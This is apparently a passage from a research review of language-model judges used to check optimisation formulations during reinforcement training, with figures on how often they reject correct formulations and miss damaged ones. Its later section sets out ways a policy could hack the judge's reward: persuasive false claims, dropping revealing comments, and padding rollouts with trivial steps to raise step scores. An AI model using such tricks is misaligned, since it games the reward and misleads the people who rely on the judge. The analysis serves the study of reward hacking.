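The small Qwen judge rejected more than half of the correct formulations, and the small DeepSeek judge missed more than half of the damaged ones. DeepSeek-V4-flash did far better, catching about twice as many damaged formulations as Li and Hai's solver-based tests, which raised no false alarms. A version with longer reasoning had a false-alarm rate of 30% and caught no more than the five votes did.

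The panel included 24 control cases, damaged only by doubling the whole objective or adding a redundant constraint. Neither change affects the best plan. Of the other 108 cases, the single sample and the five votes each caught 105. Voting therefore caught no more harmful errors than the single sample, and its benefit was fewer false alarms. The five votes also rejected 18 of the 24 controls. Only 12 controls had a doubled objective, so at least six of the rejected formulations had no fault other than a redundant constraint.

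Most of the errors wrongly reported in correct formulations were missing whole-number restrictions that the official annotations did not require. Some of these reports may have been reasonable, because many of the published NL4OPT labels match the annotations only if the variables are whole numbers. But in training, the judge would apply even a debatable preference systematically. If it required whole numbers of trays, it would penalise every correct bakery formulation that allows fractions, and the policy could then learn to restrict variables to whole numbers in problems about litres or hours, where that would be wrong.

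The same frontier judge was less precise on real outputs. Li and Hai applied it to 5,769 formulations written by Qwen2.5-7B. Measured against the labels, it rejected 96.5% of the formulations with wrong values, but also 35.6% of those with correct values, or about 700. Some of these were presumably wrong formulations that reached the correct value by coincidence, and the judge was right to reject them. Nobody checked all 700 by hand, so the number of correct rejections is unknown.

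### When are the false alarms worth it?

A judge could check only the rollouts that match the label, and training could reward those it accepts. Whether this helps depends on how many of the matching rollouts have wrong formulations. Suppose the judge performs as the five votes did on the panel without the controls, catching 97% of wrong formulations and rejecting 12% of correct ones. If 6.4% of 1,000 matches are wrong, as in Li and Hai's review of Qwen's outputs, the judge rejects about 62 wrong formulations and 109 correct ones. If 71% are wrong, as in the earlier illustration of a problem that the policy solves 2% of the time, it rejects about 690 wrong formulations and 34 correct ones.

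This favours using a judge mainly on hard problems, but a judge may be less accurate there. The panel consisted of short linear problems, each with one artificial error. Real mistakes often come from misreading the text, and a judge may misread it in the same way. Zhang and colleagues' hints suggested that different models share some weaknesses. If both the policy and the judge overlook a capacity limit, more votes will not restore it.

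Evidence about judges in other fields supports this caution but does not measure the risk for optimisation. Li and Hai, citing research on self-correction in general reasoning, say that a model's critique of its own work is unreliable in exactly the cases where the work is unreliable. *GenPRM*, a paper on step-level judges for language models in general, lists limited ability to generalise as one of these judges' weaknesses. The judge it proposes reasons and uses code to check each step before giving a verdict.

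### Can the policy learn to persuade the judge?

A judge that reads the policy's reasoning can respond to the argument as well as the mathematics. A bakery rollout might include the claim that the demand limit is unnecessary because the oven already limits bread production. This is true with four oven hours but false with nine. Li and Hai gave their judges only the problem and the formulation, without any such arguments. A training pipeline could likewise give the judge the LP file without the policy's reasoning or comments.

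StepORLM's judge reads the whole rollout, including comments. The comment about the missing loop rule made the judge's task easier, and a policy that lost comparisons because of such comments might learn to leave them out. A policy could also raise its score by adding trivial steps, since later rounds don't fix the number of steps. A rollout with one wrong step out of nine scores 8/9, but nine more trivial correct steps would raise that to 17/18. The padded rollout could then win a comparison against another rollout when both have wrong values.

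No study of optimisation modelling has shown a policy learning either trick. The evidence that policies exploit a flawed checker comes from other tasks, such as Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments. Zhou and colleagues write that StepORLM's combination of judge and solver prevents reward hacking from becoming systematic, but they support this with case studies and overall accuracy rather than an audit of matching outputs during training. StepORLM does give the solver priority, so a persuasive rollout with a wrong value cannot beat one with the right value.

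It gives no such protection when two rollouts both match, and in that case the retraining filter could make the judge easier to persuade over time. If the policy persuades the judge to approve a rollout that matches only by coincidence, the approval agrees with the solver's outcome, so the critique can become training data for the next version of the judge.
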